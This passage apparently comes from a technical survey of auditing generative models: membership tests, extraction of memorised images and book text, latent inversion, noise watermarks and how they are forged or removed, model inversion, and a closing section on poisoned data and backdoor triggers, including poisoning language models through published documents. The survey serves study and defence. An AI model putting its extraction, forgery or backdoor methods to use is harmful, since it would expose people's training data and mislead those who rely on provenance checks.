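The evidence is weaker for newer models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and closed services from OpenAI and Google, Qi and colleagues took the members from LAION and the non-members from Flickr photographs published since January 2025. They filtered the two groups to make them more alike, but differences in source and date could remain. For the closed services, they also assumed that the companies had trained on those LAION pictures.

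### The same question for language models

Language models give a tester exact token probabilities, but testing whether a single text was in their pre-training data faces similar problems. Wu and Cao, whose survey covers work up to February 2025, note that a good language model also predicts unseen text well. Treating low perplexity as evidence of membership can therefore produce many false positives. Min-K% avoids some of these but requires a suitable $k$ and threshold.

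Another approach divides the text's probability under the target by its probability under a reference model that did not train on it. Like LiRA, this corrects for text to which any model would assign a high probability, but it needs a reference model trained on data that is similar to the target's and overlaps little with it. Some researchers train the reference model on text generated by the target. Wu and Cao warn that this text may retain too much from the original training data for a clean comparison.

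Kowalczuk and colleagues cite several evaluations that found single-text tests of little use on language models with very large training sets. Dataset inference is more promising for an author or publisher with many texts, but it needs comparison texts that were not in the training data and that match the author's or publisher's texts in style, subject and date. Text written after the model's training ended was certainly not in the training data, but it may mention newer events and names. A test that detects those would wrongly classify the older texts as training data.

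## Testing whether training data can be extracted

An extraction test tries to recover a training record, or something very close to it, whereas a membership test scores a record the tester already has. A successful extraction is hard to dispute because it produces the record itself, but a failed one is weaker evidence, since a longer or better-targeted search might have found something.

### What counts as a copy

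For text, the simplest rule is that every token matches. Images need some tolerance, because a copy can differ slightly in every pixel. Nasr and colleagues call a training image $x$ extractable if an efficient procedure that does not receive $x$ as input can produce an image $\hat{x}$ within a distance $\delta$ of it. With $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the distance is

$$\ell_2(x,\hat{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}$$

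They set $\delta$ to 0.15, the distance between two images whose pixel values all differ by 38 steps out of 255. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. The rule is deliberately narrow. Stable Diffusion can generate a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama, but the nearest training images are more than 0.3 away, so the portrait doesn't count as a copy, even though it could still harm someone's privacy.

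A fixed distance cut-off fails on small pictures. On CIFAR-10, almost all the matches closer than 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images without copying any of them. Nasr and colleagues instead divided a generated image's distance from its nearest training image by half its average distance from the 50 nearest. For example, a generated car that is 0.07 from its nearest training image, with an average of 0.2, scores 0.07/(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7. A sky that is 0.06 from its nearest training image, with an average of 0.07, scores 1.7. The car's lower score means it is more likely to be a copy, even though its raw distance is larger.

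*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler version, as do several later studies. An image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This rule misses copies of duplicated training images. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a near-perfect copy is about equally close to both, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1. An auditor should therefore remove duplicates from the reference set first.

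Other researchers compare images with SSCD, a network trained to detect copies. Kowalczuk and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.75, while Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, use 0.6. In the earlier FineXtract tests, lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.6 nearly doubled the share of object pictures that counted as recovered from DreamBooth models. Extraction counts are comparable only if they use the same measure and cut-off.

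Testers should also report how many near-duplicates of each extracted record were in the training data, because recovering a company logo that appeared a thousand times is less alarming than recovering a family photograph that appeared once.

### Generate and filter

Nasr and colleagues' best-known test used Stable Diffusion v1.4, which trained on 160 million images:

1. They used CLIP features to find near-duplicates in the training set, and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
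2. They generated 500 images from each caption, each from different starting noise, for a total of 175 million.
3. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were all nearly identical to one another.
4. They compared the flagged images with the training images.

The third step is to filter for images that keep recurring. Different starting noise normally leads to different images, so a recurring one is probably memorised. Plain pixel distance also flagged unrelated images that shared a grey background, so the team cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of corresponding tiles.

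The search found 94 images within the 0.15 cut-off. The team then checked the 1,000 most suspicious images by eye and found 13 more near-copies that the distance rule had missed. They report a total of 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. With either total, fewer than one in 3,000 of the captions tested produced a copy, even though these captions were the most likely to do so.

The 50 images that the filter ranked highest were all memorised, with no false alarms. An outsider who knows some captions could therefore generate images from them, apply the filter and trust the highest-ranked results without seeing the training images. Of the extracted pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% came with an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

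Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This suggests that duplication leads to copying, but the search began with duplicated images, so it couldn't have found many copies of images that appeared only once.

The same procedure extracted 23 images from Imagen, a larger Google model, using the 1,000 most duplicated captions. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because the Stable Diffusion test also used many less-duplicated captions.

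### Diffusion models and GANs compared

Nasr and colleagues compared designs by generating about a million images from each of seven published CIFAR-10 models and searching them all for copies of training images. The search uses the training set, so it measures what the models reproduce rather than which copies an attacker could identify without it.

| Model | Design | FID | Training images found |
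|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's improved DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| Original DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |

At the same FID of 2.9, the diffusion model reproduced twice as many training images as the GAN. This compares only one pair of models, but the membership tests also suggested that diffusion models leak more about their training data than GANs do. The team also concludes that better models copy more. This trend is loose among the five GANs, since DiffBigGAN had the second-best FID but reproduced the second-fewest training images.

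Some training images can be extracted whichever type of model the developer chooses. In a separate test, 16 diffusion models reproduced 1,280 training images between them and a StyleGAN reproduced 361. The diffusion models and the StyleGAN had 244 of these images in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance. An auditor can therefore start with images that someone has already extracted from another model trained on the same data.

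Such a test can miss rare copying if it uses too few samples. Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 images from a diffusion model trained on all of CIFAR-10. At OpenAI's rate of 301 in a million, a sample of that size would contain only about three copies, and the one-third rule could miss any whose originals have duplicates in the training set. Finding no copies in $n$ samples shows with 95% confidence only that the copying rate is below about $3/n$. Guiding the sampler towards likely training images can find more copies in the same number of samples.

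### Extraction from a prefix

An autoregressive model can continue any sequence, so an auditor can supply the start of a training record and check whether the model produces the rest. The result depends on the decoding rule. Suppose the model gives each of the next 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. Sampling reproduces the whole passage about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50}$), but greedy decoding does so every time, because the correct token is always the most likely one.

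Kowalczuk and colleagues applied this to image models trained on ImageNet. Trying every training image would take too long, so they first looked for promising candidates:

1. They ran each training image's tokens through the model in a single pass and counted how many tokens it predicted correctly from the ones before.
2. They kept the five best-predicted images in each of the 1,000 classes, which gave 5,000 candidates per model.
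3. They supplied the first few tokens of each candidate and had the model generate the rest, using greedy decoding for VAR and RAR.
4. They decoded the result and compared it with the original using SSCD.

MAR doesn't output token probabilities, so the test for it hid 95% of an image's tokens and measured the error in predicting them from the other 5%.

The test recovered 698 images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. The same method reproduced no images from the validation set, so the prefixes alone don't explain the matches. None of the recovered images matched its original token for token, so an auditor who compared token sequences instead of decoded images would have reported no extraction.

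The test doesn't show that MAR's denoising loss protects its training data, because VAR-d30 has about twice as many weights as MAR-H. The test recovered nothing from the smaller versions of VAR and RAR, including RAR-XL, which is almost exactly MAR-H's size. At equal size, there is no sign that MAR is safer, although five images are too few to show that it is worse.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also contrast their 5,000 generations with the 175 million needed for Stable Diffusion. This comparison makes the prefix method look more efficient than it is, because that method used the complete training images to choose its candidates. Generate-and-filter used only captions, and it targeted a model trained on a far larger collection. A prefix test is a good way for a developer to find out what a model has stored, but it is weaker evidence of what an outsider could recover.

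Adding random noise to the outputs of VAR and RAR was not a satisfactory defence, because it reduced the attacks' success only by making the images much worse. MAR's images lost less quality.

Knowing part of a training image also helps an attacker recover the rest from a diffusion model. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and had the target model fill in each image 5,000 times. For each image, they kept the ten results on which the target model's denoising error was lowest relative to that of a model that had not trained on the image. These results were much closer to the original when the target model had trained on it.

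### Books and song lyrics

Language models can reproduce much larger works than a single picture. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, on a set of books, eleven of them still in copyright. It measures *near-verbatim recall*, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, almost unchanged blocks. Scattered short matches don't count, so a model can't score well by using common phrases.

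The highest share of a book recovered was 95.8%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them in copyright. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, and the paper explicitly does not rank the models by risk. The results show that a commercial model can store a whole book, but not how common this is. All the named models are now several generations old.

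Courts disagree about whether such a model contains copies. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of memorised song lyrics (Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*). OpenAI has appealed (Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it had never stored Getty Images' pictures (Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*). The law firm Burges Salmon notes that Getty had not argued that the model stored them. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The Munich court took the same view as before in a July 2026 case against the music generator Suno, which also plans to appeal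 (Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*).

### When copying begins

Whether a diffusion model copies its training set depends partly on how long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues trained small diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. The generated faces reached their best FID after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The number of steps before copies appeared grew with the size of the set, at about 300 steps per training image.

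With 1,024 images, copying therefore begins at about 300 × 1,024 = 307,200 steps. A developer who stops between 100,000 and 307,000 steps gets good, new faces. With about 333 images, copying begins at about 100,000 steps, just as the faces become good. With fewer images, it begins before the faces are good. With 32,768 images, copying would not begin until nearly 10 million steps.

These numbers apply to one small network trained by gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the previous ones. With Adam, the optimiser most developers use, both points come much sooner. A wider network also reaches both points sooner, but by the same factor, so widening it doesn't close the gap between them.

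Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with larger training sets even when they used the entire set at every step, so that all the models had trained on each of their images equally often at any given step. This ruled out the explanation that copying starts earlier with small sets because each image is repeated more often. When each step used only part of the set, a network trained on 1,024 faces had processed each one about 150,000 times by step 307,200.

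*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of training. To copy an image, the network must learn a sharp pull towards that image at low noise. In the simplified model, the unlearned part of a pattern shrinks as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ after $\tau$ steps, where $\lambda$ measures how much of the data the pattern affects. A pull towards one image among $n$ has a $\lambda$ proportional to $1/n$, so the time needed to learn it is proportional to $n$. The time needed to learn patterns shared by the whole dataset doesn't grow with $n$.

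Their experiments fit this account. They trained two models on sets of 2,048 celebrity faces with no images in common, and gave both the same starting noise. At first the two models produced nearly identical faces. Once memorisation began, the faces diverged, and each model's output moved closer to its own training set. The training time before copying began also grew in proportion to the size of the dataset for a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and for a masked diffusion model trained on text.

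This may explain why very large models still copy some pictures. An image that appears $k$ times should have a $\lambda$ about $k$ times as large, so the network should memorise it about $k$ times sooner. In the 1,024-face example, a face that appeared ten times would be at risk from about 31,000 steps, long before the model was ready to use. This is an extrapolation, but it agrees with the results of the Stable Diffusion search.

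Labels can also cause a model to copy its training images even when the dataset is large. Gu and colleagues found no copies when they trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but when they gave those images random labels, more than 65% of the generated images were copies. A likely reason is that when few images share a label, the network learns them as if they were a small dataset of their own. Captions on web pictures are often unique, so they may have a similar effect.

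### Are unusual or typical examples more exposed?

There are plausible arguments that unusual training examples are easier to extract, and that typical ones are. Once a model has learned the general patterns, its remaining errors are mostly on unusual examples, so those dominate the later updates to its weights. But a typical example consists of features the model sees repeatedly, so the model has less left to learn before it can reproduce the whole example.

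Several results favour the first argument. The CIFAR-10 images that membership tests identify most easily look unlike the rest of the dataset. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training set and recovered three, each of which appeared there only once. However, the same method recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion. Many of the images that Kowalczuk and colleagues extracted had unusual backgrounds, which may have helped the prefix identify a single picture.

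Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found the opposite. They first trained diffusion models on 20,000 different strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules were more common than others, so they could calculate exactly how typical each string was. At regular intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and noted when each training string first appeared. Strings built from common rules appeared earlier. The same happened with 10,000 celebrity faces. Each face was labelled for 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, and they ranked the faces by how common their combination of attributes was.

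Copying also began with fragments. To measure this, the team had to allow for fragments that match the training set by chance. If the training set contains a share $f$ of all valid fragments, and a share $c$ of the generated fragments appear in it, the estimated amount of copying is

$$\lambda_{\text{copy}} = \frac{c-f}{1-f}$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$, the estimate is 0.5, meaning that the model behaves as if it copied half of its fragments. This measure rose before any complete copies appeared, and it rose first for common fragments. During this phase the models also overused common features, which made their output blander.

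The two sets of results may be compatible because they come from different kinds of measurement. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when a copy first appeared in unprompted samples. A model that overproduces typical features will reproduce typical training examples sooner, even if it has stored unusual ones equally well. A membership test, a caption or a prefix targets a particular record, and an unusual record is easier to single out. The evidence doesn't yet show whether a model stores typical or unusual examples first, and the study leaves open whether its result holds for models that predict the next token.

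An audit should cover typical records as well as outliers. Unprompted samples are better for finding copies of typical records, while outliers need targeted tests. The study also found that models took longer to memorise datasets with more rare examples, so collecting varied data may help protect typical records as well.

### Removing duplicates

Nasr and colleagues tested deduplication by removing 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and retraining. The number of training images found in a million samples fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986.

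Duplication therefore explains only part of the copying on that dataset. The grammar experiments support this, since their models memorised strings from a set with no duplicates. Removing duplicates probably helps more with large web collections, where one picture can appear hundreds of times and the rest are too numerous for the model to memorise quickly. Nasr and colleagues expect this too, but they didn't retrain Stable Diffusion to check.

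Many developers deduplicate by removing only images with the same web address and caption, which leaves resized or recompressed copies in the training data. Comparing CLIP features catches more of these. Deduplication takes little compute compared with training, so it makes sense as a first step, but it doesn't prove that a model won't reproduce a picture that appears only once in the data.

### Stopping in time

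Early stopping prevented copying in one of Favero and colleagues' tests. They trained a diffusion model with about 500 million weights on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, far fewer than it could memorise. They stopped training as memorisation began, when the FID was 5.4, and none of the 32,768 images they generated were copies. FID was also at its lowest around that point, so stopping did not reduce image quality. By the $3/n$ rule, the true copying rate was probably below 0.01%.

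A rise in the loss on held-back images is the warning sign. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this rise comes somewhat before the model produces its first copies of training images, which gives the developer some margin.

FID is a poor test for copying. Marion and Wu calculated it against training images and against held-back images, and the two scores were almost the same even after the model had begun to copy. Both sets come from the same distribution, so generated images that resemble one set as a whole also resemble the other. In their CIFAR-10 runs, FID also got worse for a while during training and then improved again, so a developer who stopped at the lowest FID could have chosen a model that had already begun to copy.

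Marion and Wu argue that big diffusion models don't copy most of their data largely because memorisation takes longer on larger datasets, and training ends long before general memorisation would begin. This reasoning applies to a typical picture in a large collection, but not to one that appears hundreds of times. It may also fail for a model fine-tuned on ten private photographs, where the time before memorisation begins may be too short to use.

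If a model has already memorised some images, its operator can still try to block them during generation. In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that memorised prompts make Stable Diffusion v1.4 change the image by abnormally large amounts at each denoising step. They measured the normal range on about 50 ordinary prompts and had the sampler bring any step outside that range back into it. Checking for abnormal steps separated memorised from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC above 99.9%. The correction lowered the measured copying rate to zero and added about 0.01 seconds per image. Like other protections in the sampler, it does not protect a model whose weights are public.

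## Recovering the latent code behind an output

A generator turns a latent code or starting noise into an image. Latent inversion starts with an image and finds the code or noise that makes the model produce it. Editing programs use inversion to change real photographs, and model owners use it to check for hidden watermarks. It also gives auditors another way to test whether an image was in the training data.

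### Searching for a GAN's code

A standard GAN has no encoder, so the tester searches for the code by gradient descent, adjusting the code while the generator's weights stay fixed. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, minimised

$$L(x,G(z)) = \lambda_1\|x-G(z)\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,G(z)) + \lambda_3\left(\|z\|^2-d\right)^2$$

The first term compares pixels, and the LPIPS term is a perceptual loss. The last term keeps the code typical of those used in training. A standard Gaussian code of $d$ numbers has an average squared length of $d$, and the generator has hardly ever trained on codes whose squared length is far from $d$.

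The search for a latent code can go wrong even with a toy generator that turns a single number $z$ into $z^2$. Suppose the target is 4. Starting from $z = 1$ with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent on the squared error moves to 1.6 and then to 2.06, close to the right answer of 2. Starting from −1, it moves toward −2, a different code with the same output. Starting from 0, it never moves, because the slope there is zero. If the target is −1, no code can produce it, and the closest possible output is 0.

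The alternative is to train an encoder, a network that predicts the code from the image. The developer can generate as many training images as needed from known codes. Recovering a code then takes one pass through the encoder instead of a long search. The encoder is usually less accurate, so many people use its output as the starting point for a search.

When inversion fails, the size of the reconstruction error doesn't show whether the search or the generator is at fault. One way to find out is to invert some of the generator's own outputs, which certainly have a code. If the search fails on those too, the search is at fault. If it fails only on real photographs, the generator probably can't produce them, perhaps because of mode collapse.

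### VAEs and autoregressive models

A VAE's encoder gives the code directly, as the mean $\mu$ of its output distribution. The code omits some details of the image, and small deliberate changes to the image can make it inaccurate. The tester can detect both problems by decoding the code and comparing the result with the original. A search that starts from $\mu$ can often reduce the difference.

An autoregressive image model has no starting noise to recover. Its tokeniser can only convert the image back into tokens, by choosing the nearest codebook vector $e_j$ to the encoder's output $E(x)_i$ at each position $i$:

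$$k_i = \arg\min_j \|E(x)_i - e_j\|$$

These tokens describe the image, but they don't contain the random draws that selected them. The distance to the nearest codebook vector, called the *quantisation error*, measures how well the tokens fit. Zhao and colleagues report that this error tends to be lower for images the model generated than for natural ones.

### Running a diffusion model backwards

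With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes the image, so a program can try to retrace the path. *DDIM inversion* uses the ordinary DDIM update but moves to a noisier level $s$ instead of a cleaner one:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

In the earlier example, a DDIM step moved a value from 1.9 at a signal share of 0.64 to 2.04 at a signal share of 0.81, using a noise prediction of 0.4. To undo the step exactly, the program would need the same prediction. But the network computed that prediction from 1.9, the value the program is trying to find, so the program has to use the network's prediction from 2.04 instead. If that prediction is 0.5, the reversed step ends at 1.92 instead of 1.9. Small errors like this add up over many steps.

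A missing prompt adds to the error, because someone checking an image from the internet rarely knows its prompt and usually inverts with an empty one. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the mean squared difference between true and recovered noise for images with a Gaussian Shading watermark. Two unrelated noise draws would differ by 2 on average. When images were inverted with the weights of the model that generated them, the difference ranged from 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 3. Inverting Stable Diffusion 3's images with version 2.1 raised it to 1.51.

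A tester who doesn't know the true noise can check the inversion by denoising the recovered noise and comparing the result with the original image. A large difference means inversion failed. If the original program used a random sampler, the starting noise alone didn't determine the image, so inversion can't recover the noise the program used.

Some applications need only part of the noise. *OSI* (2026) trains a network to predict just the sign of each noise value in one step. For watermarks that use only the signs, this was 20 times faster than multi-step inversion and more accurate.

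### Membership tests by reconstruction

GAN-Leaks used inversion to test whether a picture was in a GAN's training data. If the generator could reproduce the picture closely, the attack labelled it a member. Some pictures are easy for any generator to reproduce, so Chen and colleagues subtracted the reconstruction error of a reference GAN, trained on other data, from the target GAN's error. This correction is simpler than LiRA's, which requires many shadow models.

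An attacker who had access only to generated samples used the closest one as the reconstruction. This achieved an AUC above 95% on GANs trained on up to 512 celebrity faces. The attack became less accurate as training sets grew. An attacker with the model's weights could still succeed on faces with 20,000 training images, but the attack stopped working beyond about 8,000 medical records or 2,000 location histories. It also worked better when the training set contained all of a person's photographs rather than a random selection.

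White-box access raised the AUC on faces by at least three percentage points compared with access to samples alone. Publishing a generator's weights therefore adds to the risk, while publishing a classifier's weights adds hardly any.

### A membership test based on starting noise

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, applied the idea to fine-tuned diffusion models. They assumed that the attacker can choose the starting noise and the prompt but sees only finished images. The attacker can't invert a picture with the target model, so the test inverts it with the public model that the target was fine-tuned from. The test then gives the recovered noise and the picture's caption to the target model and measures how closely the result matches the picture.

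Lian and colleagues' target was Stable Diffusion v1.4, fine-tuned on 2,500 photographs from COCO. In a preliminary experiment, they inverted COCO photographs with the fine-tuned model. For members, the recovered noise brought the result closer to the original than random noise did (average distance 0.25, compared with 0.40). For non-members, it moved the result slightly further away (0.54, compared with 0.50). The table gives results for the actual test, which uses the public model for inversion.

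| Version of the test | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered noise, real captions | 90.5% | 21.8% |
| Random noise, real captions | 62.2% | 7.0% |
| Recovered noise, captions written by another model | 63.5% | 5.6% |
| Recovered noise, real captions, two defences in training | 86.7% | 17.9% |

The test depends on the real captions as much as on the recovered noise. Two defences, random changes to the training images and a method that limits memorisation, had little effect on it, although they reduced a rival test that uses intermediate results to nearly random guessing. The test's average AUC across four datasets was 84.6%.

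Lian and colleagues attribute the result to a flaw in the noise schedule. Even at the noisiest step, Stable Diffusion keeps about 7% of the image's original amplitude, and they argue that the model learns to use this trace. Their experiments don't isolate that cause, because they didn't compare schedules that leave a trace with schedules that don't. DDIM inversion would encode the picture in the noise even if the schedule left no trace.

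The result covers only small fine-tuning sets. Even with a true positive rate of 21.8%, only about 18% of the candidates the test flagged would be members if one candidate in 100 were a member. A service that doesn't let users set the starting noise blocks this version of the test.

### Editing photographs and tracing images to a model

To edit a real photograph, a program inverts it, changes the prompt or code, and generates the image again. With a GAN, moving the code in a suitable direction might add a smile. With a diffusion model, the recovered noise helps keep the original layout while the new prompt changes the content. Guidance can spoil the result, because it multiplies the difference between two noise predictions, including any errors in them. A code that reproduces the photograph accurately may still give strange results when the program changes it, if it is far from the codes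 used in training.

Inversion can also help identify which model made an image, because a model's autoencoder reconstructs that model's own outputs unusually well. Zhao and colleagues tested PRADA, an attribution method that uses only token probabilities, on the memorised images from RAR-XXL described earlier. At a 5% false positive rate, PRADA separated none of the copies from their originals, while their own method, which also uses the autoencoder's errors, separated 93.5%. To choose between several models that might have made an image, they compare the image's probability under each model.

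### Watermarks hidden in the starting noise

A model owner can make images easier to trace by hiding a watermark in the starting noise. The noise affects details throughout the picture, so the pixels contain no separate pattern that compression or blurring could erase. To find the mark, the detector has to recover the noise by inversion.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) places rings in the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. The detector inverts the image and compares the recovered wave coefficients $f_i$ with the key's values $t_i$:

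$$\sum_i\left(\frac{f_i-t_i}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the recovered coefficients. A small total means a close match, and the detector converts it to a p-value, which is meant to be the chance that an unmarked image would match at least as closely. *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) used a published cut-off of 0.026 to get a 1% false positive rate on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. If the p-value were exact, the cut-off for that rate would be 0.01, so an owner should calibrate the detector on real unmarked images.

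*Gaussian Shading* (2024) hides a string of bits instead. By default, it encrypts the bits, uses them to choose the sign of each number in the noise, and draws each number's size at random. Encrypted bits look random, so the noise still looks Gaussian and image quality doesn't suffer. The detector inverts the image, reads the signs, decrypts them and counts the matching bits.

Suppose the message has 256 bits. An unmarked image matches about 128 of them by chance, and about one in a million matches 166 or more. If a service set its threshold at 166 bits and compared every image with the messages of 100,000 users, about one unmarked image in ten would match somebody. A service therefore needs a stricter threshold to identify users than to recognise its own images.

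Gaussian Shading needs a new encryption key for every image, and those keys are hard to keep track of. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) and a related method, the PRC watermark, produce fresh random-looking signs for each image from one fixed key. Someone without the key can't tell marked images from unmarked ones, even after collecting many. *FARI* (2026) describes a third group of methods that combine ring patterns with bits to better withstand changes to an image's geometry.

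Rotation is one such change. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) reproduced Tree-Ring and found an AUC of 46% on rotated images, no better than guessing, although the original work reported 93.5%. On blurred images, the AUC was still 96.5%. Rotating the pixels doesn't rotate the recovered noise in the same way, so the rings no longer match. An owner should test each kind of change separately.

### Forgery and removal

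Removing a watermark makes a generated image look unmarked. An attacker could also forge a watermark to make a real photograph appear AI-generated, or to attribute a harmful picture to a company or one of its users who had nothing to do with it.

Attackers can forge watermarks because inversion requires no secret information. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker with one watermarked image and an unrelated diffusion model can transfer the watermark to an existing photograph or to new content. The attacks nearly always succeeded against Gaussian Shading on most of the models tested. They were less successful, especially against Tree-Ring, on FLUX.1, whose design differs more from that of the attacker's model. Tamim and colleagues later repeated one of the attacks on Tree-Ring, and the detector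 accepted five of six forgeries.

The inversion errors above help explain why a different model is good enough for forgery. If the recovered noise has a variance of 1, an error of 0.57 means about 75% of the signs are right, and an error of 1.51 means about 58% are. By chance, the share would rarely differ from 50% by more than about one percentage point, even with only 16,384 numbers, the size of Stable Diffusion 2.1's starting noise. A detector that tolerates damaged images will therefore often accept imperfect forgeries too. Müller and colleagues found no threshold that rejected their forgeries but still accepted genuine images after ordinary processing.

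Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, point to another weakness. Inversion maps many different images to the same starting noise, which an attacker can exploit to forge or remove a watermark. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, report removing nine kinds of diffusion watermark with 95% to 100% success. This works because detection always depends on retracing the path from noise to image. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that an image is real.

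### Defences against forgery

Several defences appeared in 2026. *SemBind* ties the signs in the noise to the image's content, so that a mark moved to a different picture should no longer match. *CSGuard* makes correct inversion depend on a secret. *PGID* refines the inversion to recover marks that someone has tried to remove and to reject marks transferred to existing pictures. Lee and colleagues look for the distortions that inversion through another model leaves in the noise. Using two measures of distortion, G-Cos and L-SPD, they report AUCs above 90% in most tests.

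*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests these detectors under harder conditions, where the forger has the owner's own model. The table covers forgeries with newly generated content.

| Detector | Forgeries flagged | False alarms on genuine marked images |
|---|---|---|
| G-Cos | 19.7% to 24.0% | 96.8% to 98.0% of blurred images |
| L-SPD | At most 21.3% | At most 3.6% |
| PGID | 18.6% to 39.7% | 6.2% of unprocessed images, with the PRC watermark |

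These results are much worse than the AUCs suggest. An AUC averages over all thresholds, while a working detector has to use one threshold for both clean and blurred images.

Wang and colleagues' own method, Tripwire-WM, first generates a draft image and summarises its content as a string of bits. It hides the string in the sizes of the numbers in the noise, which sign-based watermarks leave unused, and generates the final image from the altered noise. If someone moves the noise to a different picture, the hidden summary no longer matches the content. The detector can then report a forgery instead of treating the picture as unmarked, and can identify which of the owner's images the forger copied.

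Tripwire-WM accepted no marks transferred to existing photographs, while SemBind accepted up to 55.0%. For forgeries with new content, Tripwire-WM accepted at most 1.8% and SemBind up to 46.2%. Tripwire-WM also accepted at least 99% of genuine marked images. These tests assume that the forger can't query the detector or obtain the network that summarises images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy of this network has no mathematical guarantee, unlike that of the watermark key. Tripwire-WM is also only about as robust to removal as the watermark it builds on.

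*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who controls the generating program can avoid a noise watermark by drawing fresh noise. Its method therefore tests a suspected stolen model instead of the model's images. The owner keeps some training images secret and checks whether the suspect model has unusually low denoising errors on them, compared with independent models. The test requires the suspect model's weights, and it can show where a model came from but not who made a particular picture.

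### Model inversion: reconstructing what a classifier learned

The similarly named *model inversion* attack instead tries to reconstruct what a classifier learned about its training data, such as the face of a person a recognition system can identify. Padariya and colleagues trace the attack to work by Fredrikson and others, who used a face classifier's confidence scores to reconstruct faces.

Simply changing pixels until the classifier is confident often produces meaningless patterns, for the same reason that small changes can fool a classifier. A generator trained on other people's faces can serve as a *prior*, which limits the search to realistic faces. With a classifier $C$ and a person $y$, a typical objective is

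$$\max_z\ \log p_C(y \mid G(z)) + \log p(z)$$

The first term favours faces that the classifier recognises as that person, and the second favours typical codes. Classifier guidance combines the same two elements, but uses the classifier to steer the generator. In model inversion, the classifier is the system under attack, and the generator may never have been trained on the person's photographs.

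A realistic result can be misleading, because the generator supplies plausible skin, hair and lighting for any face. High confidence from the target classifier doesn't prove success either, because the search maximises it. A tester should check the face with a separate recognition system and repeat the attack on a classifier trained without that person's photographs. This second classifier has no output for the person, so the tester has to target the most similar person in its training data. If both reconstructions resemble the original person equally well, the attack has not shown that the first classifier leaked that person's face.

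## Checking for poisoned data and planted triggers

Someone who supplies a model, or part of its training data, can change what the model does. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when its input contains the attacker's trigger. An attacker may be able to backdoor a language model just by publishing some documents that end up in its training data. For image generators, most backdoors require control over the training program, so the main risk is downloading a model from an untrustworthy source.

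### Unusual noise in a GAN

A GAN's only input is its latent code, so the trigger has to be an unusual code. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, trained a generator against two discriminators. One compared images from ordinary codes $z$ with the real training data. The other compared images from marked codes $z^*$, in which one number had an abnormal value, with a second dataset that the attacker had chosen. The generator tried to fool both by maximising

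$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{\text{target}}(G(z^*))]$$

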